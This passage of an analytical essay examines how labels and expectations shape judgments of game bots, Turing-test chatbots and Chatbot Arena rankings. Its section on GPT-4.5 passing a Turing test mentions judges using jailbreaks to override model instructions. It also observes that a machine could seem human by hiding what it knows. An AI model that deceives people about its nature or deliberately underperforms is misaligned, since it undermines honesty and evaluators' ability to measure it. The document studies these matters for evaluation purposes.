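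Each opponent played 48 games. Players thought the human opponent was human in 34 games, Maia in 33, the weakened Stockfish in 18 and the full-strength Stockfish in 12. Maia therefore passed for human about as often as the human opponent did, but one man played all 48 of the human games.

He and Maia were also much weaker than the average participant, who mostly beat them and mostly lost to Stockfish. Players may have assumed that a strong opponent was a machine. Great strength makes a chess opponent seem less human, whereas tougher enemies in Halo seemed more intelligent. Some of the clues were of little use. When the weakened Stockfish missed a checkmate, some players took this as a sign of a human and others as a sign of a program. Eisma and colleagues suggest that stronger players were more inclined to take Maia for a person, but with 24 players this tendency was not statistically significant.

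### Teammates believed to be human

In *Designing Persuasively using Playful Elements*, Wehbe (2021) varied both the label and the behaviour of teammates to separate their effects. Participants played Left 4 Dead 2, in which four characters fight through a zombie outbreak together. Fifteen people played with human teammates and fifteen with software, and Wehbe told five in each group the opposite of the truth. The people who played the human teammates sat in the room every time. When a participant's teammates were software, these people played separate games so that the room would sound the same.

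In interviews afterwards, participants excused the mistakes of teammates they believed were human, but judged software by its competence. One participant concluded that the teammates must be people because software was not "capable of being this good". Another, who also believed the teammates were human, described one as aggressive and another as defensive, and stood by that description after learning that they were all software. The description may have been fair, since software can also fight aggressively or defensively.

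A facilitator who sat with the participants did not know that some of the labels were false. He later recalled wondering why supposedly human teammates had not helped a stuck player, and why supposed AI players spread out as people do. "You told me AI and I thought it was AI," he said. He had watched many more games than any participant, but had explained away the evidence that the labels were wrong.

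Wehbe's evidence comes from interviews, so it gives no estimate of how much the labels mattered. A similar study with 16 players, *Are artificial team mates scapegoats in computer games*, also found that players' beliefs about whether a teammate was human or software changed how they assigned credit and blame, and made their assessments of the teammate's skill inaccurate. People may depend on labels because they have trouble telling human and AI teammates apart. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), participants recognised only 30.8% of their AI teammates as AI and 55.8% of their human teammates as human.

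Labels do not always matter, though. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), how much people contributed to a group depended on what the group did, not on whether a teammate was labelled human or AI. They saw only the group's combined results, so they had no individual behaviour to interpret in light of the label.

### Companions, tools and machines

The same question arises with language models. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch either no video or a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

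The companion group gave an average rating of 2.76, and everyone else averaged 2.40. The difference was about half a point for both cognitive and emotional capacities, while nearly everyone denied that the models had bodily feelings. The difference between the groups persisted when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard. Nobody knows the correct rating for some of these capacities, so the experiment shows that the video changed people's opinions but not whether it made them less accurate.

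The opinions had little effect on whether people accepted an AI's answers. Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, who also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system. The companion video again raised the ratings, but all four groups accepted the system's answers about equally often, between 74% and 77% of the time. The main exception was that people who had seen the machine video relied less on self-contradictory answers. Using the system also partly reversed the effect of the companion video. Companion-video viewers who had already answered the questions rated the cognitive capacities of language models at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who gave their ratings before using the system.

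### Why a label can push ratings either way

Telling people that Don't Starve had adaptive AI made them more absorbed in the game, while participants in Bazzaz and Cooper's study of Mario and Sokoban gave lower ratings to levels they thought an AI had made. "AI" meant something different in each study. Adaptive AI was an extra feature that would serve the player, and the alternative was ordinary software. An AI level designer replaces a person, and some participants objected to generative AI because of its effects on artists, jobs and the environment. Such objections can lower a rating even if the rater thinks the work is competent.

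Players can also judge an AI by comparing it with what they expected. PUBG, an online shooting game, added computer players that were deliberately weak. In interviews reported in the online appendices for *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, some people who had expected stupid bots said these were smarter than expected. Their low expectations seem to have improved their opinion, although the interviews had no comparison group.

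Experiments that assign labels to written text have found small effects or none. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, people's satisfaction with replies to patients was 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale when the label named an AI author instead of a human one. The difference in fun between levels that players thought were human-made and levels they thought were AI-made was larger, at 0.8 points. The two tasks are very different, but the contrast fits the suspicion that players based their guesses about who made a level partly on how much they enjoyed it.

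*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policy. Some were told that an AI had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how persuasive or accurate participants found the message. Perhaps readers could judge a policy argument on its own merits, while a player watching a random world or a busy gunfight has to guess more about what is happening.

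### Reviewers who know which model they are testing

An expert who tests a frontier model usually knows its name, its maker and how good it is supposed to be. When the model does something odd, the expert has to decide whether it was a blunder or a clever move, and knowing the name may influence that decision. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance.

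Expertise may help people judge an AI, but the evidence is limited. In the first Don't Starve experiment, the description had less effect on people who already knew about adaptive AI, but only five of the 21 players did not know about it. Frequent players in Bazzaz and Cooper's study were overconfident, and Wehbe's facilitator still believed false labels after watching many games. None of these people were professional evaluators, who may be more careful or have stronger expectations.

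Blind rating avoids much of the problem. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), researchers removed the models' names from the responses before rating and ordered the responses so that raters' tiredness would not count against any one model. The raters first practised on five questions and had to agree with expert ratings at least 80% of the time. They then compared each response with an expert-approved reference answer.

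An evaluator with only one new model to test can mix its outputs with those of an older model or a person. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 licensed mental health clinicians rated psychological advice without knowing who had written it. They rated the AI's advice higher for emotional empathy (3.45 against 3.05 out of 5), but the difference in scientific quality could have been due to chance. Because no clinician was told who the author was, the study cannot show how naming the author would have affected the ratings.

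Measuring that difference requires telling some raters who wrote each reply. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports four experiments. In two of them, about half of the raters weren't told who wrote each reply, and the rest were. Raters found the AI's replies more compassionate in all four experiments, so the AI's advantage probably didn't come from their expectations of AI.

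An evaluator can go further and swap the names, as Wehbe did with teammates. Suppose reviewers give these average scores to the outputs of two models, A and B (the numbers are invented):

| | Shown as A | Shown as B |
|---|---|---|
| Written by A | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Written by B | 3.8 | 3.5 |

A's outputs score 0.4 higher under either name, and A's name adds another 0.3. A test with correct names would combine the two effects, comparing 4.2 with 3.5 and finding A ahead by 0.7. Each reviewer should see a given output under only one name, and the evaluator should tell the reviewers afterwards that some names were false.

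Removing a name does not always hide the model, since a reviewer may recognise its style. To check, the evaluator can ask reviewers which model they think they rated and see whether they guess better than chance, waiting until the scores are in so that the question does not influence them. Higher scores for outputs that reviewers attribute to a famous model would not prove bias, because reviewers may have guessed the famous model whenever an output was good.

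Blinding also has a drawback when the expert has to probe the model as well as score it, because an expert who knows the model can look for weaknesses that others have found in it. One person who knows the model could therefore design the tests, and others could score the results blind. The reviewer's expectations matter much less when a program or a known answer can settle whether a result is correct.

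Many evaluators now use language models as judges, and these models have biases too. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rated one another's writing, which was labelled with the true model's name, a false name or no name. Judges rated another model's text 8 to 10 percentage points higher for informativeness when it was labelled with the judge's own name.

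However, hiding the names may not make AI judges much fairer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. Without names, they favoured their own answers by an average of 1.24 places. Showing the correct names reduced this bias by only 0.09 places, or about 8%. Most of it evidently came from something in the answers themselves, such as a familiar style.

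Evaluators can check an AI judge against people who rate the same outputs blind. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* did this with work that participants had produced using GPT and Claude models. The blind human raters scored the GPT work 0.12 points higher on average (3.52 against 3.40), while the AI judge scored it 0.29 points higher (3.85 against 3.56).

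## BotPrize and the Turing test, where people judge who is human

Many of the chess players mistook Maia for a person, and some programmers have deliberately tried to cause this kind of mistake. From 2008, BotPrize, a contest, rewarded anyone who could do so in Unreal Tournament 2004, a shooting game in which players hunt one another around an arena. The entries were bots, programs that play in place of a person. Philip Hingston described the first contest in *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (2009). In *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (2010), he asked whether artificial intelligence could convincingly simulate a human opponent or whether "simple programming tricks and deceptions" would work better.

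### The judging gun

In the first two contests, each judge played ten-minute rounds against one person and one bot and then rated both. To pass, a bot needed the top rating for humanness from four of the five judges. In 2010 Hingston made judging part of the game. Everyone, including the bots, now carried a gun that tagged an opponent as human or bot. A correct tag killed the target, and a wrong one killed the player who fired it. According to *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games* (2021), a later version removed the penalty for mistakes and counted only a judge's last tag for each opponent. Judges no longer found out during the match whether they had been right.

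A player's humanness was a simple percentage:

humanness = 100 × (tags saying "human") / (all tags received)

A bot needed more than 50% to win the grand prize, and for years none came close. The game's built-in bots were rated more human than the contest entries from 2008 to 2011, and human players did badly too. The line "Humans are not very human either!" appears on a slide in *UT^2*, a talk by a team from the University of Texas at Austin.

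In 2012 two bots passed 50%. MirrorBot, by the Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu, scored 52.2%, and the Texas team's bot, also called UT^2, scored 51.9%. The next best of the six entries scored 36.0%. Human players averaged about 40%, according to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary*.

### How the two bots worked

MirrorBot spent most of its time on ordinary tasks such as collecting weapons and fighting. Like many game characters, it navigated by moving between fixed points on a map, but Polceanu added small random deviations to make its path look less mechanical. It also faced the point after the next one on its route, so it seemed to anticipate corners.

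The bot's main trick was to copy a player who was not attacking it with a dangerous weapon. As Polceanu, Mora and colleagues explain in *The Believability Gene in Virtual Bots*, it recorded the player's movements, aim, jumps, crouches, shots and choice of weapon, and replayed them after a delay of roughly human reaction time. It swapped left with right and forwards with backwards to keep the same distance from the player. Polceanu told TechRaptor, in *Unreal Turing Test*, that the bot was "borrowing" the humanness of the player it copied. The judge was therefore watching a copy of their own movements.

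UT^2 used paths recorded in advance from human players. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen explain in *BotPrize 2012 Champion* that the bot had a store of these paths for each arena. When it was exploring or stuck, it could look up a path that started nearby and follow it. If it found none, it used the A* search algorithm, which F.E.A.R. also used, for planning.

Over many generations, the team evolved the neural network that controlled UT^2's movement in combat, favouring versions that dealt damage, avoided damage and seldom bumped into walls. A bot evolved only to kill would have developed perfect aim, Schrum told UT Austin News, so the team made its shots less accurate when it was moving fast or its target was far away. They also made the bot pursue a grudge against one opponent when it would be wiser to stop, as people do. UT^2 also used the judging gun, more often as time ran out, because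 a player who never used it might have looked suspicious.

Some of this made UT^2 a worse player, but in BotPrize, as in the chess study, an opponent that played too well could seem less human.

### Were the bots more human than people?

Gizmodo, in *How did this game bot score higher than humans*, wrote that the bots "appeared to be more human than human" and took this as a sign that the test was flawed. Real people should have scored 100%, so the judges had failed to recognise them.

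The scores were also based on very few judgements. Schrum and colleagues report 23 for MirrorBot and 27 for UT^2, so judges must have tagged MirrorBot as human 12 times and UT^2 14 times. With one fewer human tag, either bot would have missed the grand prize, MirrorBot with 47.8% or UT^2 with 48.1%.

The standard error of MirrorBot's score is √(0.522 × 0.478 / 23), or about 10 percentage points, and UT^2's is nearly the same. Each bot scored about 12 points above the human average, little more than one standard error. Together they received 26 "human" tags out of 50. If judges tagged both bots as human 40% of the time, the average rate for human players, the bots would still get at least 26 such tags about 1 time in 17. The human average was also uncertain, and these were the two highest scores among six bots, so luck probably helped both bots a little.

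The claim that the bots were more human than people therefore has weak support, since their true rates could have been somewhat above the human rate, equal to it or slightly below. Risto Miikkulainen, who led the Texas team, said that reaching 50% was "not a fluke". Two bots reached it in the same year after so many failures, which suggests real progress in imitation.

The 50% mark also means little by itself, because suspicious judges could keep every player below it and trusting judges could let a crude bot through. In the 2014 contest, none of the four human players reached 50%. MirrorBot entered unchanged and came second among the ten players with 46.7%, behind one of the humans.

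The organisers had changed the scoring again by then. Viewers watched short clips of the matches and voted on who was human, and a player's final score was the average of the viewers' result and the result from players in the game. Viewers gave humans an average humanness score of 68.0% and bots 63.6%. Players in the game gave the humans 16.6% and the bots 12.8%. Low gravity in one arena made everyone look more like a bot, because players spent most of their time gliding through the air. Polceanu and colleagues concluded that humanness should be measured relative to people under the same conditions.

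Judging can also change how people play. *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games* argues that the judging gun had this effect, so judges did not see normal play. This probably helped MirrorBot, which began copying a player who stood in front of it without attacking. Few players do that in an ordinary match, but a judge who wants a good look at someone has a reason to.

### The Turing test with language models

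In the Turing test, as Alan Turing proposed it in a 1950 paper, the judge questions both parties at once and has to pick one as the human, so general suspicion cannot lower both scores. Turing also predicted in the paper that by about 2000 an average judge would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. People often treat this as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was not part of Turing's criterion.

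Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran such a test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. They released the results as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and published them with a further experiment as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human being judged. Judges had up to five minutes and saw the two conversations side by side. The software delayed each machine's messages according to their length, so that speed would not give it away. The typical game had only eight messages.

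The machines were ELIZA and three language models: GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and LLaMa-3.1-405B. In the prompt, Jones and Bergen told each language model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. They also included recent news and other facts that a human participant would know. For some games, they added a persona, telling the model to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

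The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. A judge who guessed at random would do so half the time.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
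| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona played 254 games, about ten times the number of judgements MirrorBot received. The standard error of its score is therefore less than 3 points, too small for chance to explain why judges chose it as the human more often than the people it was up against.

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges cannot pick out the human significantly more often than chance. By this criterion, almost any machine would pass in a small enough study. On Prolific, the rate at which judges chose GPT-4.5 without the persona as the human was not significantly below 50%, but over all 141 of its games it clearly was. ELIZA was included to check that judges could recognise a machine at all, and they mostly could.

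The persona raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%, a gap of more than seven standard errors. The model was the same in both cases, so the extra paragraph of instructions cannot have given it more knowledge or better reasoning. Without the persona, its score was not reliably higher than ELIZA's in either group of participants, although GPT-4.5 could do far more than ELIZA. Anyone who used the score to measure ability would have missed nearly all of that difference.

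### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about things like the other party's job or day. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, although Turing had imagined judges asking about chess and arithmetic.

The judges who were most often right typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, because the models were trained on so many descriptions of falling in love or feeling the wind that they could easily write another. But judges chose their own questions, and few tried the unusual ones, so jailbreaks may work well, or good judges may happen to like them. The undergraduates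 asked more logic and mathematics questions than the Prolific participants, but they also did better with nearly every other kind of question.

When judges explained their choices, they most often mentioned the style of the writing (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%). Some just had a feeling. Their verdicts were more accurate when they noticed how directly someone handled questions, or when someone did not know something that "any AI should know". A machine could therefore improve its chances of passing as human by hiding what it knew, much as UT^2 did by missing shots.

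Even ELIZA's successes fit this pattern. Some judges picked it as the human because it seemed sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. Weizenbaum's users had credited ELIZA with understanding, but these judges may have thought it was human because it seemed unhelpful. By the 2020s, judges had a different idea of what a computer sounds like, and ELIZA, written in 1966, did not match it.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how closely someone's behaviour matches the judge's idea of a human and how much it differs from the judge's idea of an AI. This explains how a machine can beat real people, who vary in how typical they seem and were not told what character to play. They acknowledge that the human participants might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

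### How much of the success belongs to the persona

Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona does not undermine the result, because every AI system needs some instructions and a developer could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. They also argue that superficial tricks may be enough to make a machine fail but not to make it pass, because to pass it has to seem more human than half of the people it is compared with.

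This is a good defence of the claim that the models passed. The persona could also only work on a system able to follow it. ELIZA could not have followed the instructions, let alone stayed in character while a stranger asked about anything. But people supplied the idea of what would convince a judge. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts on seven models and picked the best combinations. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take". Like Weizenbaum's choice of a therapist for ELIZA, the persona made it easier to seem human, though it left the model with much more to do.

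MirrorBot needed even less ability of its own, since it could look human for a while by copying other players. A judge who suspected this could have stopped shooting, made an odd series of jumps and crouches, and watched for the bot to repeat it a moment later. A bad player who thought to try this would have been at least as likely to catch the bot as a good player.

### Longer and more expert tests

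Short chats with untrained judges are a weak form of the Turing test. A judge who has hours, can ask anything and knows how such systems tend to fail could learn much more. A system that relied on prepared conversations could not pass this stronger test because, as Shieber argued, it would have to store too many of them. The judge would also have many more chances to expose shallow tricks.

Jones and Bergen tested part of this reply by giving 205 new Prolific participants 15 minutes per game. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had since withdrawn, with GPT-5 and kept the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa-3.1 in 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA in 16 of 95 (17%). Both language models passed again, in games with nearly three times as many messages as before.

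The extra time may still have helped the judges. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa-3.1 scored 65% and ELIZA 27% in the shorter games, and both scored about 10 points lower in the longer ones. Each drop is about 1.6 standard errors, so either could be chance. The judges in the longer games were also different people, tested later, who may have known more about AI. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5 had in the shorter games, but the model had changed as well as the time limit.

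It is less clear what kind of expert would do better. Judges who said they knew a lot about language models, or who often used chatbots, were no more accurate than the others. Local knowledge may help a little, since students could ask each other about slang and places to eat on campus, but most of them still chose GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that the model also passed a test in Finnish, although the researchers had expected the judges to do better than Americans because models have seen much less Finnish text.

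The same paper mentions a test among rock climbers that went differently. The model got the facts and the slang right, but it could not talk convincingly about how climbing feels physically. This seems to conflict with Jones and Bergen's finding that questions about experience rarely work. Perhaps the climbers succeeded because they knew in detail what a true answer would sound like, while most judges who ask a stranger about love or the weather will accept any plausible answer. Guinzburg similarly caught ChatGPT by asking about essays she had written.

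Jones and Bergen suggest trying judges who specialize in AI or psychology, tests lasting an hour or more, rewards for correct verdicts, and practice with feedback. A model that passed under those conditions would have shown that it could stay consistent and respond sensibly on a very wide range of subjects, which is much better evidence of general ability than passing a few minutes of small talk.

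But even an expert judge would have trouble finding the upper limits of a machine's ability while it was imitating an ordinary person. If the judge sets a difficult mathematics problem and the machine replies "lol no idea", it may be unable to solve the problem, or it may be imitating someone who can't. An evaluator who wants to know which can tell the model to stop imitating a person and do its best, then check the answer.

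## Chatbot Arena, where users' votes rank the models

Unlike the judges in a Turing test, visitors to Chatbot Arena know that both answers come from machines, and they vote for the one they prefer. Researchers from Berkeley and other universities opened the website in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. By June 2026 it had more than 10 million users a month and over 82 million votes, according to Arena (2026). AI companies quote its rankings when they release a model.

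### From votes to ratings

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can vote for one, call a tie, say that both are bad, or keep chatting before deciding. The site reveals the names only after the vote, so the rating is blind, and the researchers throw out conversations that mention a model or its maker by name. The first 243,000 or so conversations averaged 1.3 turns.

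Ranking models by how often they win would favour those that had met weak opponents. The site instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every competitor a single number for its strength. If the strengths of A and B are ξ_A and ξ_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

The site looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models need never have met, provided that other models link them. It then converts the strengths to a scale familiar from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

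P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The ranks make the models look much further apart than they are. In the chat rankings for 16–22 November 2026, reported in the Chinese technology site IT之家's weekly *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503. With a 24-point lead, Carbon should win about 53 of every 100 decisive votes between them (1 / (1 + 10^(−0.06)) ≈ 0.534). Even Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1488 points, should beat Carbon about 44% of the time.

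These ratings are purely relative, since adding 100 points to every model would change none of the predictions. This is a strength when voters' standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. In the 14 pairs that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

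Voters across the whole site rejected both answers 19.4% of the time at the start of the period and 20.6% at the end. Yet Chen and colleagues estimate that the average model at the end would have scored about 78% against the average model at the start. Tracking user satisfaction alone would not have revealed this improvement.

### What a voter can check in a minute

A voter can quickly see whether an answer deals with the question, keeps to the requested length and is easy to follow. The person who asked is also about the best judge of whether a joke is funny or a letter strikes the right tone. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. Because visitors bring their own questions, a model cannot do well just by memorising a published list of answers, as Qwen2.5 could with MATH-500.

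It takes much longer to check a drug dose, a quotation from an unfamiliar book, a long proof, or a program that fails only on unusual inputs. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people compare deliberately flawed answers, and the raters judged answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

Arena acknowledged this problem in July 2026, when it introduced a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. It explained that checking facts by hand is slow and that votes may not always reflect the facts. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a claim as factual if credible sources on the internet support it. Visitors have to switch this ranking on, so the one most people see still depends on what voters noticed.

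### Correcting for style

Voters do notice length and layout. In the Halo playtests, too, ratings seem to have followed presentation as well as the program behind it. LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, tried to separate the two in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It added a term for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

ln(odds that A wins) = ξ_A − ξ_B + γz

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how much that difference matters to voters. For length, z is based on (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B), with length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Twenty extra tokens therefore give a ratio of 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS did the same for headings, lists and bold type, and estimated all the effects and the models' strengths together.

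Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If LMSYS scaled z in the usual way, by its standard deviation, then between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win 56% of the votes. That is equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points, slightly more than the gap between first and 22nd place in November 2026.

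The correction moved some models a long way. Models with scores too close to separate shared a rank.

| Model | Rank on all prompts, before → after | Rank on hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

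The two "mini" models fell furthest. Before the correction they had been level with models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably more because of how they wrote than because of what they knew.

But the correction may also go too far. A model that shows its reasoning will write longer answers, and the reasoning may make them better. LMSYS admitted that its analysis could not separate this effect from voters' liking for length, and hoped to run randomised trials. One such trial would test whether an answer wins more votes when it is padded without adding anything to it. The correction also covers only the features that somebody thought to measure. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to those features, after the site noticed that newer models had become more expressive.

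### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, gave a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* points out that Meta had optimised it for conversation and that it was not the version people could download. The released version ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025).

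Meta replied that it experimented with all sorts of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* found the reply somewhat evasive, but noted that Chatbot Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. In a statement that the blog Birchtree reprinted, Chatbot Arena's operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. They also said they were updating their rules.

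The drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference, because scores on the site are so close together. The Decoder mentions that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude Sonnet 3.7 at the time. The ranks also don't show whether the experimental version was more accurate. Still, a customer who chose Maverick because it ranked second would have got a different model from the one that held that rank.

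Birchtree compares the episode to taste tests in which people who get a single sip prefer the sweeter cola. Conversations in the Arena average 1.3 turns, so most voters judge the models after little more than one exchange. Their votes can't show whether a chatty style they liked at first would become tiresome after a week.

### Picking the best of many variants

Meta had tried other versions besides Maverick. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 private Meta variants on the main site in the month before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the site's board for models that read images. They also found 10 from Google between January and March. A developer could test many variants and publish only the best one's score.

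A developer can raise its score by luck alone if it enters several identical copies of a model and keeps the best score. Because each score has a random error, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high, and the best of 50 about 2.2. Judging from the margins in the November 2026 rankings, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 copies would gain roughly 14 points. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena calculated a gain of about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it would fade as new votes came in. An 11-point gain raises a model's chance of beating an equally rated opponent from 50% to 51.6%.

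Singh and colleagues had reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures conflict. In one place they give a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another about 50 from testing 20, although testing more variants should raise the expected highest score. Arena objected that the result depended on how widely the simulated variants differed, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily.

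Their experiment on the real site is better evidence. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069. Arena answered that the gap is within the margin of error, which is true, since each score was uncertain by about 20 points. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so a developer who could discard the lower score would have gained four places without improving the model.

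They also entered two versions of a larger Aya model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between. Fresh votes would remove any part of that gap that was due to luck, but not the rest. Arena thinks it is good for developers to choose the higher-scoring version, because a benchmark should help them find their best model. Arena is right if the qualities that win votes also make a model useful. But if a version wins because its answers are longer or friendlier, the developer will have selected it for length or friendliness.

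Practice on the site's data may have a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment cannot show how many votes the model would have gained. But a big improvement on one kind of question and little elsewhere is what one would expect from Chollet's argument about skill and preparation. Developers also had unequal access to the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared less than a third.

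Arena denied favouring large companies, saying its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. Both sides had something at stake. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes in the rankings, and the research firm Sacra reports that AI companies pay Arena to test unreleased models on its users.

### The rankings in late 2026

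Arena has since changed a good deal, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Since September 2025, it has labelled the scores of models that were on the site anonymously before release "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. It also removes votes from people whose voting looks arbitrary. In November 2025, it added a ranking based on the most expert 5.5% of prompts. In May 2026, it began counting votes from battles that start in the middle of an ordinary chat. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies had an advantage, so Arena corrected for both much as LMSYS had corrected for style.

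Since July 2026, Arena (2026) has also published provisional ratings for new models without waiting for users' votes. The ratings come from software called AutoEval, which uses models built from millions of users' preferences, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). But if voters tend to overlook factual errors, software that predicts their votes will probably overlook them too.

Other rankings rely less on the impression an answer makes. In the one for web development, voters can open the finished page and press the buttons. Another, for agents that carry out multi-step tasks, considers events during the work, such as whether users download the files or have to correct the model. In October 2026 Arena added an index of how often agents take unauthorised actions, credit claims to the wrong source or pretend to have finished.

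These rankings agree only roughly with the one for chat. In the November figures from IT之家, Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh in chat but first in web development, and it led the agent ranking by a wide margin. Its 55-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon in web development means it would be expected to win about 58% of their contests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was seventh in web development and outside the top ten in chat. A week earlier, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8 27th for chat, well below the older Opus 4.6.

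The chat votes could still be right, because a model can be more pleasant to talk to but worse at programming, and some models ran at different settings in different rankings. The web and agent rankings also lack an answer key, although their results are easier to check. A tester could measure how well chat votes track correctness by collecting blind votes on models' replies to prompts with known answers and counting how often voters chose a wrong answer over a right one.

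## NetHack and Pokémon, where people wrote part of the skill

Games are scored automatically, so nobody has to vote on who played well. But in NetHack and Pokémon, much of a system's score can come from rules or tools that people wrote for it.

NetHack is a dungeon game from the 1980s that draws its world in text characters. To win, a player must descend about 50 levels, find an amulet and escape with it, which can take hundreds of thousands of moves. Each game generates a new dungeon, with monsters and objects drawn from hundreds of kinds, and ends permanently when the character dies. According to Facebook AI's *Launching the NetHack Challenge at NeurIPS 2021*, a program cannot rewind the game to try another move. A stored list of moves is therefore useless, but knowledge of the rules still helps, and even human players often depend on long guides.

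### The 2021 contest

In *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022), Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues describe a contest they ran to see how well programs could play NetHack. Entrants could write a program's rules by hand, train the program, or combine the two. In the final round, each submission played up to 4,096 games with many kinds of character, so a program that could only play a strong fighter would do badly. The organisers ranked entries by number of wins, then median score, then mean score.

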